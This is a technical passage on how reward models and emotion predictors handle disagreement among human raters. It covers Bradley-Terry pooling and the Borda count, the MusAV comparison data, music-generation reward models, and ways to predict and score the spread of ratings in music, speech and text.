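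Averaging and voting also reduce the effect of individual mistakes, which is clearest when there is a correct answer. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, each speaker intended to express a particular emotion. Individual listeners identified it 66% of the time, while the most common answer among five listeners was right for 79% of the recordings. A similar gain is likely for perceived emotion in music when listeners' errors are careless and unrelated to each other. It is harder to claim for felt emotion, because a listener in the minority may be accurately reporting what they felt.

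Training on the average rating doesn't require many ratings from each listener. Some listeners in AMG1608 rated only 12 clips, which is very little data for learning one person's taste, but each rating still makes a clip's average more precise. Researchers can also collect the ratings anonymously, because they don't need to know which ones came from the same listener.

Finally, some questions need one answer for everybody. A music library may have room for only one mood label per track, and a café plays the same song to all its customers. If the café's owner wants the greatest total pleasure, the mean is the right number to compare, and Song C is the best choice. But an owner who mainly wants to avoid annoying people would choose Song B over Song A, although the two songs have the same mean.

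## Pooling comparisons into one reward score

The café owner can compare average pleasure only because every listener rated every song. Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, which show which answer a person preferred but not by how much. When developers pool choices from people who disagree, the resulting scores can rank answers differently than average ratings would.

### From votes to scores

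Comparisons do solve one problem with ratings, the listener effect. When listener *j* compares songs 1 and 2, it cancels out of the difference:

$$y_{1j} - y_{2j} = (s_1 - s_2) + (g_{1j} - g_{2j}) + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

Only the song effects, the listener's taste and error remain. A harsh rater and a generous one who rank songs in the same order therefore cast the same votes. Because taste remains, people who like different songs still vote differently.

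Suppose a share *q* of the pooled votes on a pair favour A, and the reward model's scores for A and B differ by *d*. The average penalty is lowest when the logistic function of *d* equals *q*, which happens when

$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If A gets 73% of the votes, *d* is about 1, as in the earlier example. If A gets half, *d* is 0 and the scores are equal.

An even vote can come from disagreement or indifference. Five of the ten listeners would choose Song A over Song B, and the other five would choose B. If the same ten people had to choose between Song B and another song that also leaves them all at 0, they would choose at random, and the vote would again be close to even. A model trained on either pair alone learns a difference of about 0. The lowest possible penalty is about 0.69 per vote for both pairs, so the developer can't detect the two camps from how well the model fits.

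Asking everyone twice would help, as it does with ratings. Allowing "no preference" as an answer would also help, as long as developers keep those answers separate. If they count each one as half a vote for each side, ten people with no preference look the same as ten people split five to five.

### Strength of preference

Votes also lose information when they aren't even. Suppose listeners value two songs as follows:

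| Share of listeners | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Y has a much higher mean value than X. But if everyone votes for the song they value more, X gets 60% of the votes and the model scores X higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The result would be the same if the minority valued Y at 500, or at 0.01.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some of the others may never learn how they could afford college.

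No algorithm can reliably determine from votes alone which option people value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values one option at 0. In the first, half the people value the other option at 3 and half at -1, for a mean of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at -3, for a mean of -1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any method that uses only votes must give the same answer for both, although the option with the higher mean is different in each.

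The example of X and Y assumes that people always choose what they value more. If each person's choices vary as the Bradley-Terry model describes, the strength of preferences does affect the vote, because people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. The 60% would choose X about 73% of the time, the 40% would choose Y more than 99% of the time, and Y would win with 56% of the votes. But this effect soon levels off. Raising the minority's value for Y from 5 to 500 would add less than half a percentage point to Y's share, because the minority already chooses Y almost every time.

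It isn't clear that developers should recover all of this intensity. Someone who gives Y a 5 may care a great deal or may just tend to give high ratings, and votes can't be exaggerated in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues think average ratings would serve the low-income students better, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The Borda count

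When there are more than two items, the scores depend on the whole set of votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled votes ranks items by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of elections. An item's Borda count is the share of votes it wins, averaged over its possible opponents. For the three songs, the shares are:

| Song | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
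|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | | 0.75 |

(The formula in the proof also credits each item with half a win against itself. That changes the numbers to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.67 but not their order.)

Song C ranks first, as it does by average rating. But A now ranks above B, even though their average ratings are equal and the listeners split evenly between them. This is because half the listeners prefer A to C, while nobody prefers B to C.

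Training adjusts each song's score until the song's predicted total of wins across all opponents matches its actual total, so a song with more wins must get a higher score. The fitted scores here are about 0.76 for C, 0 for A and -0.76 for B. The model therefore predicts that A would beat B in 68% of comparisons and lose to C in 68%, although listeners split evenly on both pairs. No set of three scores can reproduce all three votes.

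The order of A and B also depends on Song C. Suppose C had mildly annoyed all ten listeners, and each had rated it -0.1. B would then win every comparison with C, and the average win rates would be 0.75 for B and 0.5 for A. B would overtake A even though nobody had changed their rating of either song. In the same way, a reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

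Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the five people who love Song A falsely say they prefer B to C, C's average win rate drops to 0.5 and all three songs tie for first place.

The Borda count and the mean give the same order under some conditions. It is enough that people's deviations from the mean are independent from item to item and follow the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. The three songs break this condition, because the ratings of A are widely spread and those of B and C aren't spread at all. It is not enough for the majority to side with the mean on every pair, as another example from the same paper demonstrates:

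| Item | Value | Mean | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.6 |
| Q | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

Everyone who values Q at 1 values P at 0. P has by far the highest mean value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Q still gets the highest score because it wins 90% of the votes against R.

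Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked their theorem in a simulation with items numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each item below 0.8 at its own number. For items from 0.8 upwards, half the people valued each at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so these divisive items still had the highest means. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the mean. The Borda count fell from about 0.9 for items just below 0.8 to about 0.45 for the item at 0.8, which moved the items with the highest means to the middle of the ranking.

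The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any item any score, and no information about who is voting. In practice, votes are limited, a neural network has to give similar answers similar scores, and annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt rather than any two answers in the dataset. A real reward model's ranking may therefore differ from the Borda count. But the model still has to combine conflicting votes, and An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that it applies a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

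### Comparisons of emotion in MusAV

Music makes it easier to see how often people's votes conflict, because several listeners have compared the same clips. For *MusAV* (2022), Bogdanov, Lizarraga-Seijas and colleagues collected 2,092 thirty-second previews from Spotify, covering 1,404 genres. They grouped the clips in threes and had three people compare each pair within a group. The 20 annotators had a background in music and technology, and some were the researchers' colleagues or students. For each pair, they said which clip had more arousal and which had more valence, or answered "same". They judged perceived emotion, and the software played all clips at equal loudness because louder music seems more energetic.

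Bogdanov and colleagues chose comparisons partly because earlier research had found them easier to make and more consistent than ratings. Listeners still disagreed. Over 6,255 comparisons, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for arousal and 0.39 for valence, which the team describes as fair to moderate.

Researchers who collect comparisons practically have to pool them across people, because a collection the size of AMG1608 contains almost 1.3 million pairs, far too many for one person to compare. But experimenters who considered dividing such a task among several people found it problematic, because individuals ranked excerpts by expressed emotion so differently.

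Bogdanov and colleagues responded to disagreement by publishing several versions of their data, from lenient to strict.

| Pairs kept | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| At least two answers alike and no direct contradiction | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| All three answers alike | 46.8% | 38.8% |
| All three answers alike, in a consistent group | 24.9% | 18.3% |

Even the lenient version is stricter than a majority vote. If two people choose the first clip, it keeps the pair when the third answers "same" but drops the pair when the third chooses the second clip. For comparison, three people choosing between the clips by coin toss would all agree on 25% of pairs.

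A group of three passes the consistency check only if all three of its pairs meet the lenient standard and the rankings don't contradict each other. For example, if the annotators place X above Y and Y above Z, they should also place X above Z. For valence, the check removes more than half of the pairs on which everyone agreed, because their groups contained a contradiction or another pair that missed the lenient standard.

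A group can fail without anybody contradicting themselves:

| Listener | Highest valence | Middle | Lowest valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Three listeners can each have a clear order for clips X, Y and Z while their majority preferences form a cycle, with two listeners putting X above Y, two putting Y above Z, and two putting Z above X. This is Condorcet's paradox. MusAV's strict filter would drop these comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on them would give all three clips the same score.

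### Accuracy on the pairs that remain

Bogdanov and colleagues used these versions to test nine models that predict arousal and valence from audio. They counted how often a model put two clips in the same order as the annotators, leaving out pairs labelled "same". For valence, one model trained on the 744 excerpts from DEAM's first year correctly ordered 70.8% of the pairs in the lenient version and 81.2% in the strictest, the latter being the best valence result of any model.

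The model was the same in both tests, so the ten-point rise comes entirely from the choice of pairs. Wrong labels in the lenient version may have lowered its score. The strict pairs may also be easier, because people agree more readily when two clips are very different, and a model can more easily compare such clips too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first would make the strict version's 81.2% a fairer estimate of how good the model is.

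Neither percentage shows how well the model would predict one listener's answer. A single prediction can match all three annotators on the 38.8% of valence pairs where they agreed, but at most two of the three on the others, so no ordering of the clips could match more than about 80% of the individual valence judgements. Even the 70.8% was measured on filtered data, which excluded more than a third of the valence pairs because they failed the lenient standard.

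Unanimity among three people is also weak evidence that listeners in general agree. Suppose 60% of a population hears more valence in the first of two clips. Three people drawn at random will all give the same answer 28% of the time, and almost a quarter of those unanimous answers will match the minority view. Some of MusAV's strictest labels may therefore reverse if other people judge the same clips. Bogdanov and colleagues published every annotator's raw answers, so researchers can study the disputed pairs instead of discarding them.

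### Reward models for generated music

Music generators now have reward models trained on pooled votes about which of two clips is better. Because the votes are about quality and preference rather than emotion, these models are more like chatbot reward models than mood predictors.

In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators compared 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 music generators. They chose the more musical clip in each pair and, separately, the one that better followed the instructions given to the generator. The paper's reward model gives each clip one score for musicality and another for following instructions. Ma and colleagues first trained it on about 110,000 pairs judged by an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, and then on 6,647 human judgements, some of them ratings from another dataset. They left tied pairs out of the Bradley-Terry training. In 78.2% of 500 test pairs,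 the model picked the clip that the annotators had judged more musical.

When other annotators judged the same 500 pairs, they matched the original musicality labels only 75.2% of the time. Ma and colleagues take the closeness of this figure to the model's accuracy as a sign that their benchmark is sound. It doesn't show that the model has reached the limit, because the same rate of agreement between people is compatible with different limits. If 85% of people prefer the same clip in every pair, two people drawn at random will agree about 75% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular clip will match 85% of votes. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half evenly split, two people will also agree 75% of the time, but no model can beat 75% except by luck. Developers need several votes on each pair to know how much the model could still improve.

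The annotators also rated their confidence in each musicality choice from 1 to 5, with instructions to base the rating on how large the gap in quality seemed. These ratings roughly indicate how strong each preference was, which votes don't record. But the Bradley-Terry formula used in training doesn't include them, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TuneJury entirely on human judgements, using 17,554 pairs from four public sources. Three consist of votes by crowd workers or by visitors to Music Arena, a website where people compare generated clips. In the fourth, SongEval, professional musicians rated songs on five aesthetic scales, and Kim and colleagues turned the average ratings into comparisons.

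| | Ma and colleagues' model | TuneJury |
|---|---|---|
| Human training data | 6,647 pairs and ratings | 17,554 pairs |
| Pairs labelled by AI | about 110,000 | none |
| Scores for each clip | musicality, following instructions | overall preference |
| Accuracy on its own test pairs | 78.2% (musicality) | 70.9% |
| Accuracy on 1,340 Music Arena pairs | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| Ties in training | left out | counted as half a vote each way |
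| Information about the voter | none | none |

TuneJury's accuracy varies a lot depending on the source of the test pairs. It is 67.4% for AIME, a set of crowd workers' votes that supplies most of the pairs, and 90.8% for SongEval. Kim and colleagues attribute the high SongEval figure to keeping only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. MusAV shows the same effect. Without the SongEval pairs, TuneJury's overall accuracy would be about 68%.

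Kim and colleagues prefer comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently, and they describe the result as a probability for a whole population. TuneJury estimates that probability well. In one group of test pairs, it gave the higher-scoring clip a 65.5% chance of winning on average, and that clip won 64% of the votes. But the probability can't show whether individual listeners are unsure or firmly disagree with each other, and counting a tie as half a vote for each clip removes one of the few clues.

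Music Arena also lets people answer that both clips are bad. Kim and colleagues excluded these answers from training, and Ma and colleagues excluded them from their version of the Music Arena test. Of 674 comparisons from April 2026, 25% ended in "both bad" and 10% in a tie. Kim and colleagues count these as signs that voters disagree more about recent generators, but someone who rejects both clips is judging absolute quality and may not disagree with other voters. A model trained only on differences between scores can't represent that judgement.

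Little direct evidence shows how much Music Arena's voters disagree. Two of TuneJury's creators judged 30 pairs without seeing the votes. One matched the recorded vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. Perhaps the two researchers listen for similar things, which differ from what the website's visitors listen for. But Kim and colleagues rightly say that 30 pairs are too few to establish a ceiling on accuracy.

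A pooled score matters more when another model is trained to raise it. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had a small music generator produce 900 clips, then retrained it on the 10% that TuneJury scored highest. With the most aggressive training setting, the average score rose from -0.26 to 0.15, while the generator's output moved further from a reference collection of real music. The improvement is in TuneJury's own score, so the experiment doesn't show whether listeners liked the new clips better, or which listeners did.

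Neither project compares ways of handling disagreement, and a literature search found no study that does so with reward models trained on music emotion ratings. Such a study could use AMG1608, which includes individual ratings. A researcher could turn each person's ratings into comparisons, train one model on the pooled comparisons and another on the average ratings, and test how well each predicts the judgments of people whose ratings were not used in training.

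Anyone pooling these comparisons into one reward score will have to decide how much each listener counts. A listener who rated 12 clips supplies 66 comparisons, while the one who rated 924 supplies 426,426. Unless the researcher gives each person equal weight, that one listener will outweigh thousands who rated 12 clips each.

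## Predicting the spread of listeners' ratings

Each clip in AMG1608 has enough ratings to show roughly how they are spread. As well as averages and comparisons, a researcher can use the ratings to train a model that predicts this spread from the sound. The researcher first has to decide how to describe the spread.

### Histograms, Gaussians and mixtures

A histogram is the most direct description. For Songs A, B and C, a researcher might divide the scale from -1 to 1 into five bins of equal width and record the share of listeners in each. Song A's shares are 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The model outputs a probability *q* for each bin, and training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded shares *p*:

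$$H(p, q) = -\sum_b p_b \log q_b$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of each bin equals the share of listeners who chose it. For Song A the minimum is about 0.69, while a model that gives every bin a probability of 0.2 gets 1.61. Cross-entropy also equals the average, over the ten listeners, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the bin each listener chose. A model trained with cross-entropy on individual ratings can therefore learn that there are two camps, whereas a model trained with squared error on the same ratings learns to predict 0.

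Bins lose detail, though. All the ratings for songs B and C fall in the middle bin, so both songs get the same target even though everyone mildly likes C. Narrower bins would separate them but leave fewer listeners in each. On the valence-arousal plane, nine bins in each direction make 81 cells, far more than the number of raters for any AMG1608 clip. Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between bins. If a listener rated a song 0.8 and the model gave that bin too little probability, the penalty is the same whether the missing probability went to the next bin or to the opposite end of the scale.

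Labels such as "sad" and "tender" are already discrete categories, so they don't need binning. *Emotion-aware Personalized Music Recommendation with a Heterogeneity-aware Deep Bayesian Network* (2024) labels the music in its recommendation system using a network trained on Emotify's 400 pieces to predict a distribution over moods.

A Gaussian, or bell curve, needs far fewer numbers. On one scale it has two, the mean and the standard deviation. On the valence-arousal plane it has five: the two coordinates of the mean, and the two variances and one covariance that make up the covariance matrix. The covariance is positive if listeners who give a clip higher valence also tend to give it higher arousal. Five numbers are much easier to estimate from 20 ratings than 81 cells are.

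A Gaussian fits Song A's ratings badly. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, it peaks at 0, a rating no listener gave. It implies that about 20% of listeners would rate the song within 0.2 of zero and another 21% would rate it outside the scale.

A mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. Two Gaussians centred on -0.8 and 0.8, each with a weight of one half, describe Song A's camps well. But with few ratings, a flexible mixture can fit an accidental cluster as if it were a camp.

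Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, use a Beta distribution, which has only two parameters but stays within the scale. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, they combine the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* into one number:

$$c = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1$$

The first parameter is *c* times *m*, and the second is *c* times 1 - *m*.

Song A's rescaled mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so both parameters are about 0.28. When both are below 1, the curve is highest at the two ends, which is roughly right for Song A. But the curve can show two groups of listeners only if their ratings are extreme. If the ratings were 0.4 and -0.4, both parameters would be about 2.6, and the curve would have a single peak in the middle, like the Gaussian.

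### How acoustic emotion Gaussians work

Wang and colleagues describe two older ways of predicting the spread of ratings on the valence-arousal plane. One divides the plane into a grid and trains a separate model for each cell, but the outputs aren't strictly probabilities. The other trains a separate model for each parameter of a Gaussian, so it doesn't use the connection between valence and arousal and can produce combinations that no Gaussian could have.

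Their own model, acoustic emotion Gaussians (AEG), connects sound to emotion through "topics", which are types of sound that recur across many clips. It processes a clip as follows:

1. Cut the clip into overlapping segments of about 0.4 seconds and describe each with 144 measurements of its sound.
2. Compare each segment with *K* Gaussians, fitted beforehand to segments from a large collection of music. Each Gaussian covers segments that sound alike and defines one topic.
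3. Calculate the probability that each segment belongs to each topic, and average over the segments. The results are the clip's topic weights, *θ*<sub>1</sub> to *θ*<sub>K</sub>, which add up to 1.
4. Give each topic a second Gaussian, *G*<sub>k</sub>, on the valence-arousal plane, and combine these using the clip's weights.

The predicted distribution of a rating *e* is therefore a mixture:

$$p(e) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, G_k(e)$$

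The weights depend only on the sound, so the model can predict ratings for a clip that nobody has rated. It learns the centre and width of each *G*<sub>k</sub> from listeners' ratings. Because nobody knows which topic produced which rating, Wang and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the topics and improving the Gaussians.

Suppose there are only two topics, Song A has equal weights on both, and their Gaussians start at 0.3 and -0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rating of 0.8 is much more likely under the Gaussian at 0.3, so the expectation step assigns 87% of the rating to that topic and 13% to the other. It divides the ratings of -0.8 the opposite way. The maximisation step then recalculates the widths and moves each Gaussian's centre to the weighted average of the ratings assigned to it, about 0.6 and -0.6. Another round brings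 the centres to about 0.75 and -0.75, close to the two camps.

In real training, many clips share each topic, so its Gaussian settles around the ratings people tend to give music with that kind of sound. If a Gaussian has only one or two ratings, it can shrink to a point or a line. Wang and colleagues found that stopping training after about 7 to 11 rounds avoided this and improved predictions for new clips.

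A prediction with two peaks doesn't necessarily mean that listeners will disagree. The topic weights are averages over segments, so a song that is quiet for half its length and loud for the rest will have some weight on calm topics and some on energetic ones. The model would then predict that some listeners will call the song calm and others energetic, even though they might all rate it in the middle.

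For most of their evaluation, Wang and colleagues reduce the mixture to a single Gaussian. Its mean is the weighted average of the topics' means, and its covariance is the weighted average of their covariances plus the spread of the topics' means around the new mean. If two equally weighted topics have means of 0.8 and -0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1, the single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65. This is almost the same broad curve as a Gaussian fitted directly to Song A's ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian is inadequate when responses have two peaks, and they point out that a program searching for music by emotion can use the full mixture.

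### Scoring a predicted distribution

The usual score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

The KL divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction. For a model that gives each of Song A's five bins a probability of 0.2, it is 1.61 - 0.69, or 0.92. It is infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to a bin that a listener chose.

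KL divergence penalises a model more for predicting too narrow a spread than for predicting one that is too wide. If the ratings follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the model predicts the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.4, the divergence is 0.81. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it is 0.32. Wang and colleagues average the divergences in both directions, which removes this asymmetry.

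The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, it always lies between 0 and 1. For Song A, a prediction that gives every bin equal probability scores about 0.40, while one that puts all the probability in the middle bin scores 1, the worst possible score. Unlike the two divergences, the Wasserstein distance takes the distance between bins into account, because it measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

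Some researchers convert distributions into yes-or-no labels before scoring them. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, counts an emotion as present if its share is above 1 divided by the number of emotions, or 0.25 when there are four. If the raters' votes are 40% angry, 40% sad and 20% neutral, a prediction of 45% angry and 45% sad counts as perfect. So does a prediction of 35% angry and 35% sad, with the rest split evenly between the other two emotions. This makes results easier to interpret, but it discards much of what the model was supposed to learn. Chou therefore reports KL divergence as well.

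### Results on AMG1608

Wang and colleagues trained AEG on two thirds of AMG1608 and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until they had a prediction for every clip. They compared AEG with support vector regression, an established method that here predicted each parameter of the Gaussian separately, and with a constant guess based on all the training ratings.

| Method | Average KL divergence | *R*² for valence | *R*² for arousal |
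|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.223 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector regression | 0.712 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| AEG with 128 topics | 0.705 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| AEG with 256 topics | 0.708 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

*R*² is the share of the variation in the clips' mean ratings that the model explains. The average of 20 listeners' valence ratings has a reliability of about 0.90, so noisy ratings aren't the main reason *R*² is low for valence. The sound features, or the way the models used them, missed most of what makes people in general rate one clip as more positive than another.

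AEG's best divergence is only about 1% lower than that of support vector regression, so the table gives little reason to prefer AEG for accuracy. Both do much better than the constant guess, but that doesn't show that either can predict disagreement, because a model that predicts each clip's mean correctly gets a much better divergence even if it gives every clip the same spread. A more informative baseline would combine the regression's predicted means with one average covariance for all clips.

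The target in this test is also a single Gaussian, fitted to each clip's ratings. For a clip like Song A, a model would score best by predicting a broad curve that peaks at 0. The test therefore can't show whether AEG's mixture helps with clips that divide listeners into distinct groups, which is the main reason to use one.

A model can predict the distribution of listeners' ratings and still discount dissent. AEG's optional annotation prior gives less weight to ratings far from a clip's mean. It also gives less weight to whole clips on which listeners disagree, so a model that is supposed to learn about disagreement gets the least training from the clips where listeners disagree most. A rating's weight is the height of the clip's fitted Gaussian at that point, and a wide Gaussian is low everywhere. Ratings with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both scales get 16 times the weight of the same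 pattern of ratings stretched to a standard deviation of 0.8.

The versions of AEG in the table use means from training without the prior and covariances from training with it, because the prior improved the KL divergence. The prior also made the covariances smaller, which may have helped because reducing a mixture to a single Gaussian adds the distances between topics to the predicted spread. Without the prior, the predictions may therefore have been too wide. If so, giving dissenting ratings less weight improved the score by offsetting a separate error.

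### Sampling error with few raters

AMG1608's 15 to 32 ratings per clip are unusual. Many collections of speech and text have five or fewer raters per item, and the recorded shares are then rough estimates. If a share *p* of the population would choose a label, the standard error of the share among *n* raters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If exactly half the population would choose a label, the share recorded from five raters has a standard error of about 0.22, so a recorded share of 20% or 80% would not be unusual. The table gives the consequences for such a label.

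| Raters | Standard error of the share | Chance that all give the same answer | Average KL divergence of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.11 | about 1 in 500,000 | 0.03 |

The last column is above 0 because even a model that correctly predicts an even split differs by chance from the ratings of a few listeners. Researchers who test on small panels should therefore compare a model's score with this floor, not with 0.

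The error does less harm in training than in testing. A recorded share is as likely to be too high as too low, and these errors tend to cancel out over many similar clips. Errors in measures of disagreement don't cancel out in this way. Entropy, the lowest cross-entropy that any prediction could achieve, is 0 for a unanimous panel and 0.69 for an even split between two labels, but panels of five judging an evenly divided item have an average entropy of only 0.58. A model trained to predict the entropy of small panels would therefore learn to predict too little disagreement.

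A common remedy is to add a small number to each label's count, so that no label has a share of 0. In one experiment with four emotions, Chou adds 0.75 to each count. Five unanimous votes for "happy" then give "happy" a 72% share and each other emotion about 9%. This allows for the possibility that people who weren't asked would have chosen another label, but it also makes real unanimity look like mild disagreement.

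### Evidence from speech and video

Little of the recent work on predicting spread uses music. Chou's dissertation tests models on speech, using six sets of labels from four collections of recordings, including ones in which raters could pick several secondary emotions. In all six sets, models trained on vote shares came closer to the raters' distribution than models trained only on the most common label. The average KL divergence was 0.11 for the former and 0.13 for the latter.

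Chou also trained models on the same vote shares using KL divergence instead of cross-entropy, and their average was much worse, at 0.18. The two penalties differ only by a constant and should lead to the same predictions, so something else in the training probably differed, such as the scaling of the penalty. The advantage of vote shares over single labels needs confirmation, because it is smaller than this unexplained gap.

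The case for keeping disputed recordings in the test is stronger. Requiring a majority would have removed 45% of the recordings on average, and 92% for the MSP-Podcast collection's secondary emotions. On the MSP-Podcast recordings where no single emotion got the most votes, a model trained only on recordings with a majority had an F1 score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Training on all the recordings raised the score to 0.47. The second model also had almost nine times as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from the disagreement.

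Pinitas and Maglogiannis tested directly whether a model can predict how much people disagree. They used recordings of video calls from two collections, RECOLA (six raters) and SEWA (three raters). For each three-second window, a small network predicted the mean and standard deviation of the ratings. The table gives the concordance correlation between the predicted and actual values for the version that combined all available signals and predicted both numbers with one network.

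| Collection and scale | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RECOLA, arousal | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| RECOLA, valence | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| SEWA, arousal | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| SEWA, valence | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The network always predicted the spread less well than the mean, and for arousal in RECOLA it hardly predicted the spread at all. This is partly because a standard deviation calculated from three or six ratings is very noisy. The SEWA results show that some disagreement is predictable, though perhaps partly from the mean, since ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Predictions of how strongly the ratings cluster or produce outliers were close to useless in both collections.

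A model can also output a distribution without learning anything about disagreement. In *Emotion as a Distribution*, Lin, Yang and Chen (2026) trained a system on speech and its transcripts to predict probabilities over a nine-by-nine grid of valence and arousal, each rated from 1 to 5. The target for each recording was a Gaussian centred on the mean rating with a standard deviation of 0.5, whether or not its two or three raters had agreed. Songs A and B would therefore have the same target.

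Lin and colleagues report that the predicted spread barely correlated with the spread of the raters' valence and arousal scores (-0.06) or with their disagreement over emotion categories (0.09). When they halved the width of the target, the predictions became sharper and classification accuracy hardly changed, so the predicted spread mostly reflected the target width the designers chose.

The paper's system gave more probability to a second emotion when at least one rater had voted for it. But a fixed-width Gaussian centred on the output of an ordinary regression model showed this effect more strongly. The mean rating already reflects some of the disagreement, because a dissenting rater pulls it towards the other emotion.

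Lin and colleagues also tried adding Gaussians to the target for the emotions that a minority of raters had chosen. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, but the concordance correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.61. They treat this as a negative pilot result. It isn't strong evidence against mixtures, because each extra Gaussian was centered on a typical position for its emotion rather than where the dissenting rater had placed the recording.

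They report another failure that is easier to explain. To make the penalty sensitive to distance, they tried penalising probability by its squared distance from the mean rating. The system tended to put all its probability in one cell, because any spread around the mean adds to the penalty. To avoid this, a distance-based score would need the full set of ratings as its target.

### Evidence from text

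Some researchers have tried to recover the spread when a dataset provides only one label per item. Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023), in *SeedBERT*, trained several copies of a language model on the same single labels, each with a different random starting point, and treated the copies as stand-ins for annotators. They tested this on transcripts of 500 film-review clips that five people had labelled. The copies' majority vote identified the main emotion 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. This gain in accuracy doesn't show that the copies disagree as people do. Their disagreement comes from the random starting points, which have no obvious connection to differences between listeners or readers.

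The annotations that Sampath and colleagues collected are more informative. Agreement (kappa) was only 0.41 when they asked for the emotion most present in a clip, but 0.71 when they asked for all the emotions present. Much of the apparent disagreement came from forcing people to choose one part of a mixture they all recognised. Similarly, a histogram of single choices for a bittersweet song might show half the listeners choosing "tender" and half choosing "sad" even if everyone heard both.

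Language models could in principle replace panels of annotators, but so far their answers match people's labels better than they match people's uncertainty. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labelled by three to five people. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the distribution of those answers with that of the human labels.

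| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The second column of numbers shows that the models' answers varied only slightly more on the comments that divided people. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, did about twice as well because its training included the human labels. Qwen3-8B has the lowest divergence of the other four, which Inoshita and colleagues attribute to its often answering "neutral" and so avoiding large errors. Adjusting the models' outputs to fit a sample of human labels reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but it remained much higher than RoBERTa's.

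Some of each divergence is sampling error, because the human panels were small. The 2,000 comments were also chosen to include a high share of disputed ones. In a quarter of the 2,000, no two annotators chose the same label, compared with 6% of the whole collection, and divergence was highest on such comments. Neither point explains why RoBERTa did so much better on the same test.

How Inoshita and colleagues obtained the distributions may matter more. They asked each model which emotions a comment expressed, not how a group of people would divide over it. Repeated answers to that question show how much the model's own answer varies, and a model could give the same answer every time yet still be able to predict that people would disagree. Asking it to estimate the share of people who would choose each emotion might work better. All four models were also small, so the figures may understate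 what the strongest models can do.

When Inoshita and colleagues had the models rate sentences from EmoBank, another text collection, the models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.49 and 0.67 for valence but only between 0.19 and 0.34 for arousal. For music, AEG and support vector regression predicted arousal better than valence. The results probably differ because words often state whether something is good or bad, while tempo and loudness convey energy. A language model that predicts readers' emotions well may therefore be poor at predicting how listeners will respond to a recording.

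## Reward models that output a distribution

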